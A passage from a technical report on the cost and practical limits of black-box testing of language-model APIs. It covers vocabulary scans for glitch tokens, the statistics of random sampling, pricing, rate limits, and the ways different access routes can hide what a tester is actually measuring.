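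Real prompts run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so exhaustive testing covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model can receive. Testers can extend it to slightly longer sequences when they have reason to suspect particular tokens. The 478 anomalous tokens that Waligóra confirmed in GPT-4 form only 228,484 ordered pairs, which would cost about $1.50 to test at V4.1 Flash prices. Following each of the 478 with every token in GPT-4's vocabulary would take about 48 million calls and cost about $320. Such a test might catch effects like the one in DeepSeek-V3, where prompts made of several glitch tokens stopped the model from acting as a chatbot, but it would miss every fault caused by a combination of ordinary tokens.

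### What a random sample can show

For sets larger than these, testers have to sample. They define a population of prompts, draw from it at random and count the failures. Even a sample of *n* prompts with no failures puts an upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate, the same limit that applies to the tokens a scan has passed.

Suppose the model fails on a proportion *p* of the population. The chance that *n* independent random trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

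(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a sample of *n* trials with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the tester needs 46,000 trials. A single failure among the 30,000 raises the 95 per cent limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1 in 6,300.

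Testing for a failure that is ten times rarer costs ten times as much. With 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens per trial, the 30,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $6 on GPT-6 Luna and $480 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million trials, which would cost $600 on Luna and $48,000 on Astra. Rare failures can still matter in a popular product, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them fails 10,000 times a day.

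The limit holds only for the population that the tester sampled. A sample of everyday customer questions doesn't measure how often the model fails when someone is trying to break it, because that person will search for the worst prompt rather than draw one at random. Random sampling is also very unlikely to find a single hidden trigger. If one pair of DeepSeek-V3's tokens caused a disaster, 30,000 random pairs would have about a 2 in a million chance of including it. The tester could correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 even though the trigger still existed.

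The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand prompts built from ten templates may behave more like ten trials than 30,000, because the model tends to pass or fail all the prompts from a given template. Sending one prompt 30,000 times at a temperature above zero gives a limit that applies only to that prompt.

The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The limit also rises to about 6/*n* if the tester looks for twenty kinds of failure and wants 95 per cent confidence in all twenty limits together. The result applies only to the version of the model tested.

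### What recent audits cost

Two recent studies had much more ambitious goals than testing whether a model can copy a token. One audited commercial models and reported the cost. The other tested open models and estimated what such a test would cost through a commercial API.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, looked for signs that models had trained on particular texts, including public benchmark questions. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will score misleadingly high on it. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a document and checked whether it predicted the next token correctly, then repeated the request with extracts from similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to help with unfamiliar text, but they help less with memorised text and sometimes replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

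Testing every position in every document would be expensive, and most of the calls would be wasted. Adding the extracts changed only about 10 per cent of predictions in the open models the researchers studied. They therefore chose positions where the preceding words also appeared in the extracts, and tested at most 16 per document. With 100 documents and two calls per position, each dataset needed at most 3,200 calls. Choosing positions this way took about a third as many calls as choosing them at random would have.

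The whole audit of five commercial models cost at most $133.06:

| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.3 million | 1.3 million | $73.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3 million | 0.9 million | $37.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.2 million | 4.6 million | $9.74 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.5 million | 0.9 million | at most $8.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2 million | 0.9 million | $3.07 |

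Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and at those prices the formula gives exactly $73.59. Output accounts for $32 of that, although the method compares only one token per call. The researchers allowed replies of up to 512 tokens, and many reached that cap. A lower cap would probably have made the audit much cheaper.

The spending did not produce a clear answer. The method separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets well on 11 open models with known training data. It was unreliable on the two Claude models because, in 93 per cent of replies to prompts without extracts, they responded as a chat assistant instead of continuing the document. The scores for Kimi and DeepSeek did not clearly separate older texts, which the models had probably seen, from texts published in 2026. A larger budget would not have solved either problem.

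*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) presents a test for whether one company's model derives from another's. Language models tend to remember recent training examples slightly better than early ones. A developer who kept a record of the training order can therefore measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each example and check whether it rises with the example's position in that order. If the developer shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

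The effect is tiny, so the test needs a huge sample. The researchers estimated the cost for 8 million sequences of 8 tokens each, at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini: $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. The model would predict each token after the first from the ones before it, which would take seven calls per sequence, or 56 million calls. These calls would use 224 million input tokens, costing $89.60, and 56 million output tokens, also costing $89.60, for a total of $179.20.

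This estimate is for a test that nobody ran through that API, and it is probably too low because it counts only the text of the sequences. If GPT-4.1 mini adds formatting tokens in the same way as GPT-4o, each call has at least six more input tokens, which adds $134 and brings the total to about $314. The prompts are so short that the formatting would use more tokens than the text.

The estimated cost per call is still far lower than in Waligóra's scan, mainly because GPT-4.1 mini was much cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. The model's price and the test's design affect the bill as much as the number of calls does. A test that makes 56 million short calls to a small model can cost about the same as one that makes thousands of long calls to a large model.

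### How prices are moving

Prices for small models have fallen quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna originally cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI cut these prices by 80 per cent, to $0.20 and $1.20, on 30 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the pressure on OpenAI to cheaper open-weight models from China. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Franzen reported that OpenAI credited improvements in how it runs the models and caches their input. The cost of the 200,000-token scan on OpenAI's Luna models therefore fell from $11 to $2.20 and then to $1 in under two months.

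The cost of scanning OpenAI's most capable model rose instead. In July that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, priced at $5 and $30, and a scan without reasoning would have cost $55. GPT-6 Astra took its place in September, at $100 a scan, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has lowered the cost only to $80. An auditor who wants to know about the most capable model cannot save money by testing Luna instead, because a different model may have different faults.

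DeepSeek's prices have gone both down and up. The January 2025 scan of V3 took 141,396 calls. It would have cost about $1.73 at the standard list prices at the time, $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, assuming 25 input and 5 output tokens per call. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2026 when it announced a permanent 75 per cent discount on its V4 models. By the end of June, DeepSeek was planning to charge extra at peak hours.

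DeepSeek raised prices more than it had planned in June. Under that plan, a million output tokens from V4 Pro would have cost $1.77 at peak hours, but by early September they cost $3.96. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the new peak prices for the V4 models were four times the earlier level. Off-peak prices were half the peak prices, so they had roughly doubled. The change took effect on 17 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026).

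Even this increase added at most about $8 to the cost of a vocabulary scan. At the new peak prices, the 200,000-token scan cost $10.56 on V4 Pro and $3.52 on V4 Flash. The increase would matter much more to someone testing pairs of tokens or running millions of trials.

On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, changed its prices again and began sending V4 Pro requests to Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). A scan of V4 Pro that was under way at the time would have finished on a different model.

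Marketplace prices can change from day to day. On OpenRouter, the price of one version of V4 Flash fell by 90 per cent on 24 October and returned to its old level two days later, according to overfeed.news. The cost of the scan would have dropped from $3.52 to 35 cents, then risen back to $3.52. A published cost therefore needs a date, the name of the seller and the token counts, so that readers can recalculate it at their own prices.

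### Who still cannot afford to test

Almost anyone who can open a paid account can afford to scan a small model's vocabulary. Testing agents is far more expensive. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. At each step, the program usually sends the model the whole history so far, so the input keeps growing.

Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and takes 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history: 500 that the model writes and 1,500 that come back from its tools. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, which makes

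2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 input tokens

for a single run. On GPT-6.2 Astra these cost $20.40, and the 25,000 output tokens cost another $1. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the cost of the input.

Most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so caching can cut the cost of the run from $21.40 to about $3, before any fees for tools. This assumes the cache works at every step, so that the model reads 2.45 million tokens from it at $0.40 per million and stores 100,000 new ones at $10 per million.

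Even at $3 a run, a rare failure is expensive to rule out. Under the 3/*n* rule, a tester needs 300 runs without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100, which would cost about $900. Excluding 1 in 1,000 would cost about $9,000, and 1 in 10,000 about $90,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time from one that fails 10 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 430 runs of each, or about $2,600 in all if both cost $3 a run.

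Someone must then read the results. The record of one 50-step run is about 100,000 tokens long, the length of a novel, and might take a person five hours to read. Having GPT-6.2 Astra grade the records instead would cost at least 80 cents per record, or $240 for 300 runs.

Reasoning has a similar effect on tests with one exchange. If a hard question takes 5,000 reasoning tokens, 30,000 trials on GPT-6.2 Astra use 150 million reasoning tokens and cost $6,000, compared with $480 without reasoning. A lower price per token may not save money if the model uses more tokens to answer.

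A company can treat these sums as a routine expense, but a student or a small charity may be unable to pay them even once without free credits from a provider. Each new version also needs its own test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so an auditor keeping results current would have had to pay for the full set of runs twice within three months.

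## Rate limits and how long a scan takes

The January 2025 scan of DeepSeek-V3 used 141,396 calls, two for each of 70,698 tokens. That many calls can take from nine minutes to more than six months, depending on the account's rate limit.

### The running-time formula

Each kind of limit sets a minimum running time. In minutes, these are:

- queries ÷ requests allowed per minute
- total tokens ÷ tokens allowed per minute
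- queries × seconds per reply ÷ (60 × calls allowed at once)

"Queries" means all calls, including repeats. "Total tokens" covers input and output, and "seconds per reply" is the time from sending a request to receiving the full answer. The scan takes at least as long as the largest of the three results, and the limit that produces that result is the binding one.

Suppose an account may send 2,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, with up to 500 calls in progress at once. Each call uses 30 tokens and takes two seconds. A scan of 141,396 queries would take 71 minutes if only the request limit applied, 8.5 minutes under the token limit alone and 9.4 minutes under the concurrency limit alone. With all three limits in place, the scan takes 71 minutes, and raising the token or concurrency limit would save no time. If the provider removed the request limit, the scan would take 9.4 minutes.

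On this account, the token limit divided by the request limit is 250 tokens per call. When calls average more than that, a scan reaches the token limit before the request limit. A model that reasons before answering can easily use more than 250 tokens per call.

The tester's own script can slow a scan more than any of the provider's limits. A script that waits for each two-second reply before sending the next call takes 79 hours to finish the example scan. To use the full 2,000 requests a minute, a script must keep about 67 calls in progress at once.

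This may explain part of the running time of the GPT-4 scan. Waligóra reports 18 hours for the first pass and two for confirmation, and gives API rate limiting as the main reason. The first pass averaged about 93 calls a minute, or one every 0.65 seconds. A script sending short calls one at a time could easily run at that speed without reaching any limit. The confirmation stage ran faster, at about 135 calls a minute if each repeat was a separate call, but a fixed request limit should have held both stages to the same pace. Waligóra doesn't give the account's limits or say how the script scheduled its calls, so the cause is uncertain. At the first pass's pace, the 141,396 DeepSeek queries would take about 25 hours.

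A script also has to spread its calls evenly. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that the company may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a burst can fail even when the total for the minute is within the limit. The API then returns error 429, the standard code for too many requests. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit, so retrying immediately uses up more of it. OpenAI's *Rate limits* recommends exponential backoff, in which the script waits longer after each failure and adds a small random delay so that many calls aren't all retried at once.

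### How DeepSeek's policy changed

Willison (2025) wrote about DeepSeek's rate limit policy in *DeepSeek API Docs* on 18 January 2025, eight days before publicising the scan. At the time, DeepSeek stated in its documentation that "DeepSeek API does NOT constrain user's rate limit", and warned that replies might be slow when its servers were busy. Willison had seen no other hosted language model API without rate limits.

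However, an FAQ that DeepSeek had online by June 2024 described a limit on each account that changed with current traffic and the account's recent use. DeepSeek's *FAQ* still had the same wording in February 2026, and added that the company could not raise the limit for individual accounts. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two pages is that DeepSeek had no fixed cap but could slow or restrict heavy users when it ran short of capacity. The researcher who scanned V3 noticed no limit, perhaps because 141,396 very short calls put little load on the servers.

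By late November 2026, DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* set fixed limits of 500 simultaneous calls for V4 Pro and 2,500 for Flash. A call counts from when the customer sends it until the reply is complete, and all of an account's API keys share one allowance. Any call above the limit fails with error 429. Customers can request a higher limit at no extra charge, and DeepSeek decides how much to grant based on their "actual business needs".

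DeepSeek lets customers label each call with a user ID. Even after it raises an account's limit, it holds each ID to the original 500 or 2,500 calls and counts all unlabelled calls as one user. A tester with a raised limit of 2,000 for V4 Pro therefore needs to split calls among several IDs to use the full limit, because unlabelled calls are still capped at 500 in total.

DeepSeek probably introduced the caps between late April and late July 2026, but it did not announce the change in its change log (*更新日志*). The caps apply to the V4 models, which DeepSeek launched on 24 April, so in this form they cannot be older than that. *DeepSeek API*, a third-party price list that seems to predate 24 July, has the same figures. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, quoted them in mid-August.

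DeepSeek gives no reason for its concurrency caps. When it introduced peak-hour prices in August, it said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", as translated in Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. APIYI, a reseller, links both the caps and the price rise to a shortage of capacity, which is a plausible interpretation but not one DeepSeek has confirmed.

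The new caps are high enough to run a vocabulary scan quickly. With two-second replies, 500 concurrent calls allow 15,000 requests a minute, and the example scan takes about nine minutes. At Flash's cap of 2,500, it takes less than two minutes. A concurrency limit is much more restrictive when replies are slow. If each reply took a minute, 500 concurrent calls would allow only 500 requests a minute, and the scan would take 4.7 hours.

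### Current limits by account tier

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rate limits for several account tiers. The table shows how long the 141,396 queries would take under these limits, first with 25 input and 5 output tokens per call and then with 200 reasoning tokens added to each reply. These times assume the tester's script is fast enough to use the whole allowance.

| Account tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Short replies | With reasoning |
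|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | 5,000 | 1 million | 28 min | 2 h 21 min |
| OpenAI Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | 14 min | 35 min |
| OpenAI Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | 9 min | 9 min |
| Anthropic Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | 35 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Anthropic Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output | 14 min | 1 h 37 min |
| Anthropic Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output | 11 min | 36 min |

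The OpenAI rows apply to its Astra and Sol models, and the Anthropic rows apply to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which share one allowance. Cheaper models often have higher limits. For example, an OpenAI account on the Grow tier can send Luna 30,000 requests a minute.

With short replies, the request limit determines the scan time in every row. With reasoning, the token limit does so in every row except OpenAI's Grow tier, and the two companies count tokens differently. Anthropic counts the output tokens the model generates, while OpenAI counts either the maximum reply length the customer has set or an estimate of the tokens in the request, whichever is larger. The table assumes a maximum of 1,000 tokens, to leave room for replies that need more reasoning than average. If a tester left the maximum at 4,096, the scan would take 9.7 hours on the Build tier, even if every reply were five tokens long.

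OpenAI moves an account up automatically once its total credit purchases reach a set amount: $5 for Build, $100 for Launch and $500 for Grow. The higher tiers are poor value for a single scan, since buying $500 of credit to reach Grow would save 19 minutes on the scan with short replies. Anthropic sets tiers by an account's history and standing but doesn't publish its thresholds, and customers can also request a higher tier. New Anthropic accounts may start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which the company doesn't list.

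Google's higher rate-limit tiers require both spending and a waiting period. According to its July 2026 documentation, an account reached Tier 1 by setting up billing, Tier 2 by paying $100 and waiting three days after its first payment, and Tier 3 by paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. Even a well-funded auditor who opened an account for one project would spend a month below the top tier.

Google doesn't publish its request limits for each model, so customers have to look them up in their own accounts. Pasaribu asked for the daily limits on the paid tiers in a post on Google's developer forum, *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits*, and was told to check the project's own settings. A daily limit can matter more than the limit per minute. An account limited to 1,000 requests a minute and 10,000 a day would use up its daily allowance in ten minutes at full speed and need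 more than 14 days for the example scan.

Google may also limit how fast an account spends money, to $10 in any ten minutes on Tier 1 and $200 on higher tiers. This adds a fourth term to the formula, total cost ÷ spending allowed per minute. On Tier 1, a $20 scan would take at least about 20 minutes, however many requests the account could send.

Limits have risen quickly. Until September 2025, an OpenAI account on the lowest paid tier could send GPT-5 only 30,000 tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). At that rate, the example scan would have taken about 2 hours 20 minutes. OpenAI then raised the limit to 500,000, and limits for its most capable models now start at a million.

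#### Fixed versions can have lower limits

Careful testers prefer a snapshot, a dated version of a model that the provider promises not to change during the test. Some providers allow far fewer requests to snapshots. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Rate limits* listed 30,000 requests a minute for the company's Qwen3-Max model in mainland China, but only 60 for that model's September 2025 snapshot. The example scan would take five minutes on Qwen3-Max and 39 hours on the snapshot. An older snapshot of another model, Qwen-Long, was limited to three requests a minute, so the scan would take almost 33 days.

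The tester can use the faster version and check it for changes, for example with the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues describe. But anyone who later wants to repeat the scan exactly will need the snapshot, and its rate limit may be even lower by then.

#### Companies that host other companies' models

Testers can also use open-weight models hosted by companies that set their own rate limits. In *申请提高RPM* ("Request to raise RPM"), posted on NVIDIA's developer forum, a tester of DeepSeek V4 Pro asked NVIDIA to raise a limit of 40 requests a minute to 200. The test had 500 conversations of about four turns each, or 2,000 calls, so one run took 50 minutes. The tester wanted to do three or four runs a day. At 40 requests a minute, the example scan would take two and a half days.

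SiliconFlow, a Chinese hosting company, had a much tighter limit for DeepSeek-V3 and R1. In December 2025 its documentation listed 30 requests an hour for these two models, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 a minute ordinarily. At 30 an hour, the 141,396 queries would take 196 days. Customers who had not verified their identity could send only 100 a day, so the same queries would take them nearly four years. SiliconFlow had said in July that spending more would not raise either model's limits.

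### What batch processing changes

Batch requests cost less than live calls and don't count toward their rate limits. Providers instead cap the size of the batch queue, and this cap can be surprisingly low for new accounts.

The example scan contains about 3.5 million input tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets a Build account queue 3 million tokens, so the tester must split the scan and submit the rest once some of the first part has finished. A Launch account can queue 200 million. Anthropic limits the number of requests instead, allowing up to 100,000 in a batch and 200,000 in the queue on the Start tier. The scan would need two batches, but both could be queued at once. In July, Google's Tier 1 limits were 3 million tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10 million for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

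The disadvantage of batch processing is an uncertain wait. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for handling rate limiting* describes it as suitable for work that can wait hours or days, and does not guarantee when results will arrive. That is usually acceptable for a one-off scan. But a scan with a first pass, a quick recheck and a full confirmation needs three batches, one after another, because each stage depends on the previous one's results. If each batch took a day, the scan would take three days, although the same calls might take less than an hour if sent live.

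This delay affects agents most. An agent's next request includes the result of its last action, so a 50-step run would need 50 successive batches, which would take about seven weeks at one batch a day. Batch processing can run thousands of such agents in parallel, but it cannot shorten each run.

### Why providers limit use

Providers set rate limits mainly because their capacity is limited. A model runs on a limited number of expensive chips, and each call occupies part of one until the reply is complete. When demand exceeds what the chips can handle, the provider has to refuse some calls or slow them all down. MindStudio reports that Anthropic raised its limits in May 2026 as the Colossus 1 data centre came into use. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but had seen 80-fold growth on an annualised basis.

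Some providers limit sudden increases in traffic as well as total volume. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that rate, a test with long prompts would take about two and a half hours to go from one million tokens a minute to the 40 million allowed on the Grow tier. A vocabulary scan stays below the threshold, because even 30,000 requests a minute at 25 tokens each use only 750,000 tokens a minute.

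OpenAI, Google and SiliconFlow all give fairness as a reason for rate limits. Server capacity is limited, so without a cap one customer's large job could delay everyone else's calls. This is a good argument for limits when the servers are busy, but a weaker one for a fixed cap at quiet hours, when a scan would not delay anyone else. DeepSeek's earlier policy of changing limits with traffic fitted the argument better, but it made running times harder to predict.

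Limits also control costs. A faulty script can send the same request thousands of times overnight, and Google says its spending limits protect against unexpected charges. Anthropic says its low starting limits for new accounts help guard against fraud and abuse. Someone using a stolen card or a false identity can do less damage on an account with a low limit.

Rate limits work better against some kinds of abuse than others. A cap on requests directly prevents users from overloading the service, but it does less to stop harmful use of the model, which may take only a few calls. Providers also use limits to slow the copying of a model through its API, and a limit on volume slows a vocabulary scan just as much.

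### Was the missing limit necessary?

Finishing the DeepSeek scan's 141,396 calls in 24 hours requires about 98 calls a minute, or only four in progress at once if each reply takes two seconds. The lowest standard tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic allow at least ten times that rate. Even with a limit of 100 requests a minute, the researcher could have finished the scan in about 24 hours. Having no limit was therefore not essential, but it saved valuable time. The whole project took about a day, and a scan that ran for most of it would have left little time to sort the results, correct mistakes in the script or try odd tokens in other prompts.

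Rate limits matter much more for larger tests. Pairing GPT-4's confirmed glitch tokens with its whole vocabulary would take 48 million calls. If each reply took two seconds, those calls would take about 11 hours at DeepSeek's current limit for Flash, a week at 5,000 requests a minute and 11 months at 100. Testing all 16.4 billion pairs of DeepSeek-V3's tokens would take five months even at Flash's limit.

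A long running time becomes a barrier when the model changes before the scan ends. According to DeepSeek's change log, the API name "deepseek-chat" pointed to V3 from 26 December 2024 until 24 March 2025, when it switched to V3-0324. A tester would have had to send about 67 queries an hour to finish a 141,396-query scan in those 88 days. At 30 an hour, the scan would have been 45 per cent complete when the model changed. A later version, V3.1-Terminus, was available under the same name for only a week, so scanning it would have required about 14 queries a minute.

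SiliconFlow ran its own copy of V3, so it could have kept the model unchanged for longer. But after 196 days the results would have applied to a model that DeepSeek no longer served. For most purposes, a limit of 30 an hour prevents a complete scan.

Some useful tests are still possible. In ten hours a tester could check 300 randomly chosen tokens and, if none failed, be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the vocabulary was faulty. But the tester could not produce a list of the faulty tokens, which someone filtering a model's input would need.

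Spending caps can stop a test more abruptly. When an Anthropic account reaches its monthly cap, $500 on the Start tier and $1,000 on Build, its calls fail until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit. A vocabulary scan with short replies would normally fit within either cap. A $9,000 series of agent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, would take nine calendar months on the Build tier, and the model might well change in that time.

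## Choosing an access route and knowing what it hides

A tester can often reach the same model in several ways. The developer sells access through its own API, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Google may resell it. If the weights are public, other companies can host the model, and the tester can download and run it. These routes differ in which settings the tester controls, what information comes with each reply, and how sure the tester can be that the named model produced the reply.

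| Route | Control and information | Fixed version | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Only the settings the developer allows | Often available | Filters and unannounced changes |
| Cloud reseller | Similar, with small differences | Often available | Filters that differ from the developer's own |
| Third-party host of an open-weight model | Varies by host | Depends on the host | Compressed weights, hidden instructions or a different model |
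| Own or rented hardware | Everything, including embeddings and every token's probability | Yes, for as long as the tester keeps the files | Results that don't match the commercial service |

### What the tester can still control

Besides temperature and log-probabilities, two features are especially useful in testing. Some APIs offer prefilling, which lets the tester write the start of the model's reply. The tester can begin the reply with "The string is" and an opening quotation mark, so that the next token should be the one under test. Some APIs also return the model's reasoning, which can show whether the model misread a token from the start or made an error only in the final answer.

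Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable general-access model, offers very little of this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the API rejects prefilled replies, customers should leave out temperature and two related settings, and nobody can switch reasoning off. For Fable 5, the first model in the series, Anthropic's *migration guide* adds that the API never returns the raw reasoning, only a summary on request. Some of these restrictions date from April 2026, when developers found that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected custom temperatures and hid its reasoning by default, as one of them complained in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*

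OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, launched in September 2024 with a fixed temperature, no log-probabilities and hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, launched four months later, showed its full reasoning, but its API also rejected requests for log-probabilities.

These restrictions make some tests much more expensive. Waligóra's scan of GPT-4 relied on a temperature of zero, one-token replies and log-probabilities, so a tester could not repeat it on Fable 5.2. Without log-probabilities, the tester has to ask the model to copy each token many times to estimate how often it succeeds. Estimating a rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 calls, whereas a log-probability gives the rate in one call. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with 25 input tokens and 205 output tokens per call, 96 calls cost 81 cents for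 each token tested.

Cloud resellers may handle the same settings differently. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature permitted on Amazon's Bedrock service. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the OpenRouter marketplace ignores the temperature setting for that model instead of rejecting it. Ignoring it is worse for a tester, because a script that sets the temperature to zero will run without warning and the write-up will report a setting that was never applied.

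Filters can also differ between routes. Anthropic updated Fable's biology filter on its own platform on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services to follow, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Two testers using different routes could therefore have received different results that week from the same model for the same biology question.

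Third-party hosts of open-weight models vary more. *API-TAIL* (2026) classified 36 endpoints on OpenRouter that served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. Ten used weights compressed to about four bits per number, added their own system message or ignored the requested temperature. A developer's own endpoint can also run the model in an unexpected way. The same team had earlier found one that applied a presence penalty, which discourages the model from reusing tokens.

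A related setting, the repetition penalty, could ruin a vocabulary scan because common software applies it to tokens in the prompt as well as the reply. A penalty of 1.1 divides a positive score by 1.1, so a score of 20 falls to 18.2, and the correct copy becomes about six times less likely relative to any unpenalized token. The scan could then misidentify a normal token as a glitch token because of the host's setting.

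Running the weights avoids these problems and is the only route that gives the tester the embeddings. It requires suitable hardware, leaves out any filters and hidden instructions in the commercial service, and is impossible for closed models such as Claude.

### When the vocabulary is secret

A vocabulary scan needs a list of tokens, and Anthropic has not published a tokenizer for Claude 3 or later models. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr worked out the tokens by asking Claude to repeat a text and streaming the reply. Anthropic's servers sent one token at a time, so the breaks in the stream showed where each token ended.

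In February 2026 a developer tried a cheaper approach, described in *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter*. Anthropic's endpoint for counting the tokens in a message is free to use, but the account must have a positive balance. The letter "a" gave a count of 8, with one token for the letter and seven for the message's formatting. Another string with a count of 8 should therefore also be a single token.

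This method can only check whether a given string is a token, so the developer needed strings to test. GPT-4's published vocabulary supplied about 29,000 of the tokens the developer found, and all the published tokenizers together supplied about 93 per cent of them. The rest came from sources such as word lists, repeated punctuation and runs of spaces. The developer checked 276,640 strings and confirmed 36,495 as tokens. At the reported five to seven checks a second, this would take 11 to 15 hours.

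The first results contained three kinds of error, all because the endpoint processed text in ways that Anthropic had not documented:

- **Line breaks:** The endpoint removed line breaks from the end of a message. A string made of one token and a line break therefore looked like a single token, which caused 683 false positives.
- **Control characters:** It also removed most invisible control characters. The resulting counts of zero or less misled the script into accepting 311 more strings.
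- **Digits:** Messages that began with a digit had eight formatting tokens instead of seven. The script therefore rejected 1,006 real tokens, almost all of them three-digit numbers.

The developer fixed all three by putting a section sign (§) on each side of the string and subtracting the count for two section signs alone:

tokens in *s* = count(§*s*§) − count(§§)

The sign doesn't merge with its neighbours, and it keeps the string away from both ends of the message. In a check of 1,000 random tokens, the new method was at least 99.8 per cent accurate.

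The developer then used the list to estimate token counts for whole texts. The estimates were about 99 per cent accurate for English prose and 95 to 96 per cent for code, so the list covers common tokens well. These figures are weak evidence of how well it covers rare tokens, which matter most in a search for glitch tokens. Claude's equivalent of " SolidGoldMagikarp" would probably be a string that was common only in Anthropic's own data, so borrowing candidates from other companies' vocabularies is a poor way to find it. The developer had checked only about 28,000 of 392,000 candidates containing characters outside basic English text.

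A later version of the project, described in *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0*, tried about 485,000 candidates and confirmed 38,360 tokens. It tried 75 per cent more candidates than the earlier version but confirmed only 5 per cent more tokens. Useful guesses may be running out, but Claude could still have many tokens that nobody has guessed.

The list is also out of date for newer models. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, which produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text. The counting endpoint accepts different Claude model names, so a tester can recheck all 36,495 strings against a new model in about two hours. Sending a list of that size to Fable 5.2 once would then cost about $307, again assuming 205 output tokens per reply.

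### Shortlisting with a related open model

If a closed model shares its vocabulary with an open-weight one, researchers can use the open model's embeddings to choose which tokens to test first. In September 2025, one researcher did this for GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss.

The researcher calculated the length of each token's embedding vector in GPT-oss. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, but most of these were reserved tokens or bytes that never occur in valid text, so they were of little use. The non-English tokens with the longest embeddings were more interesting. They included Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, and words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word meaning "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India.

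The researcher then picked the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language. To save money, the researcher gave each model only four attempts per token, which took 200 calls per model. Testing the whole vocabulary would have taken 800,000 calls per model. The published table has GPT-5 results for 49 of the tokens. GPT-5 got 19 of them wrong on all four attempts and the other 30 right at least once. Claude 4, the control, was right every time, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

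A model that translates a token correctly 47 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of getting all four attempts right. The shortlist can also miss tokens that only GPT-5 mishandles, so it is a cheap way to find examples but cannot be used to count GPT-5's glitch tokens.

### How a tester can measure the wrong system

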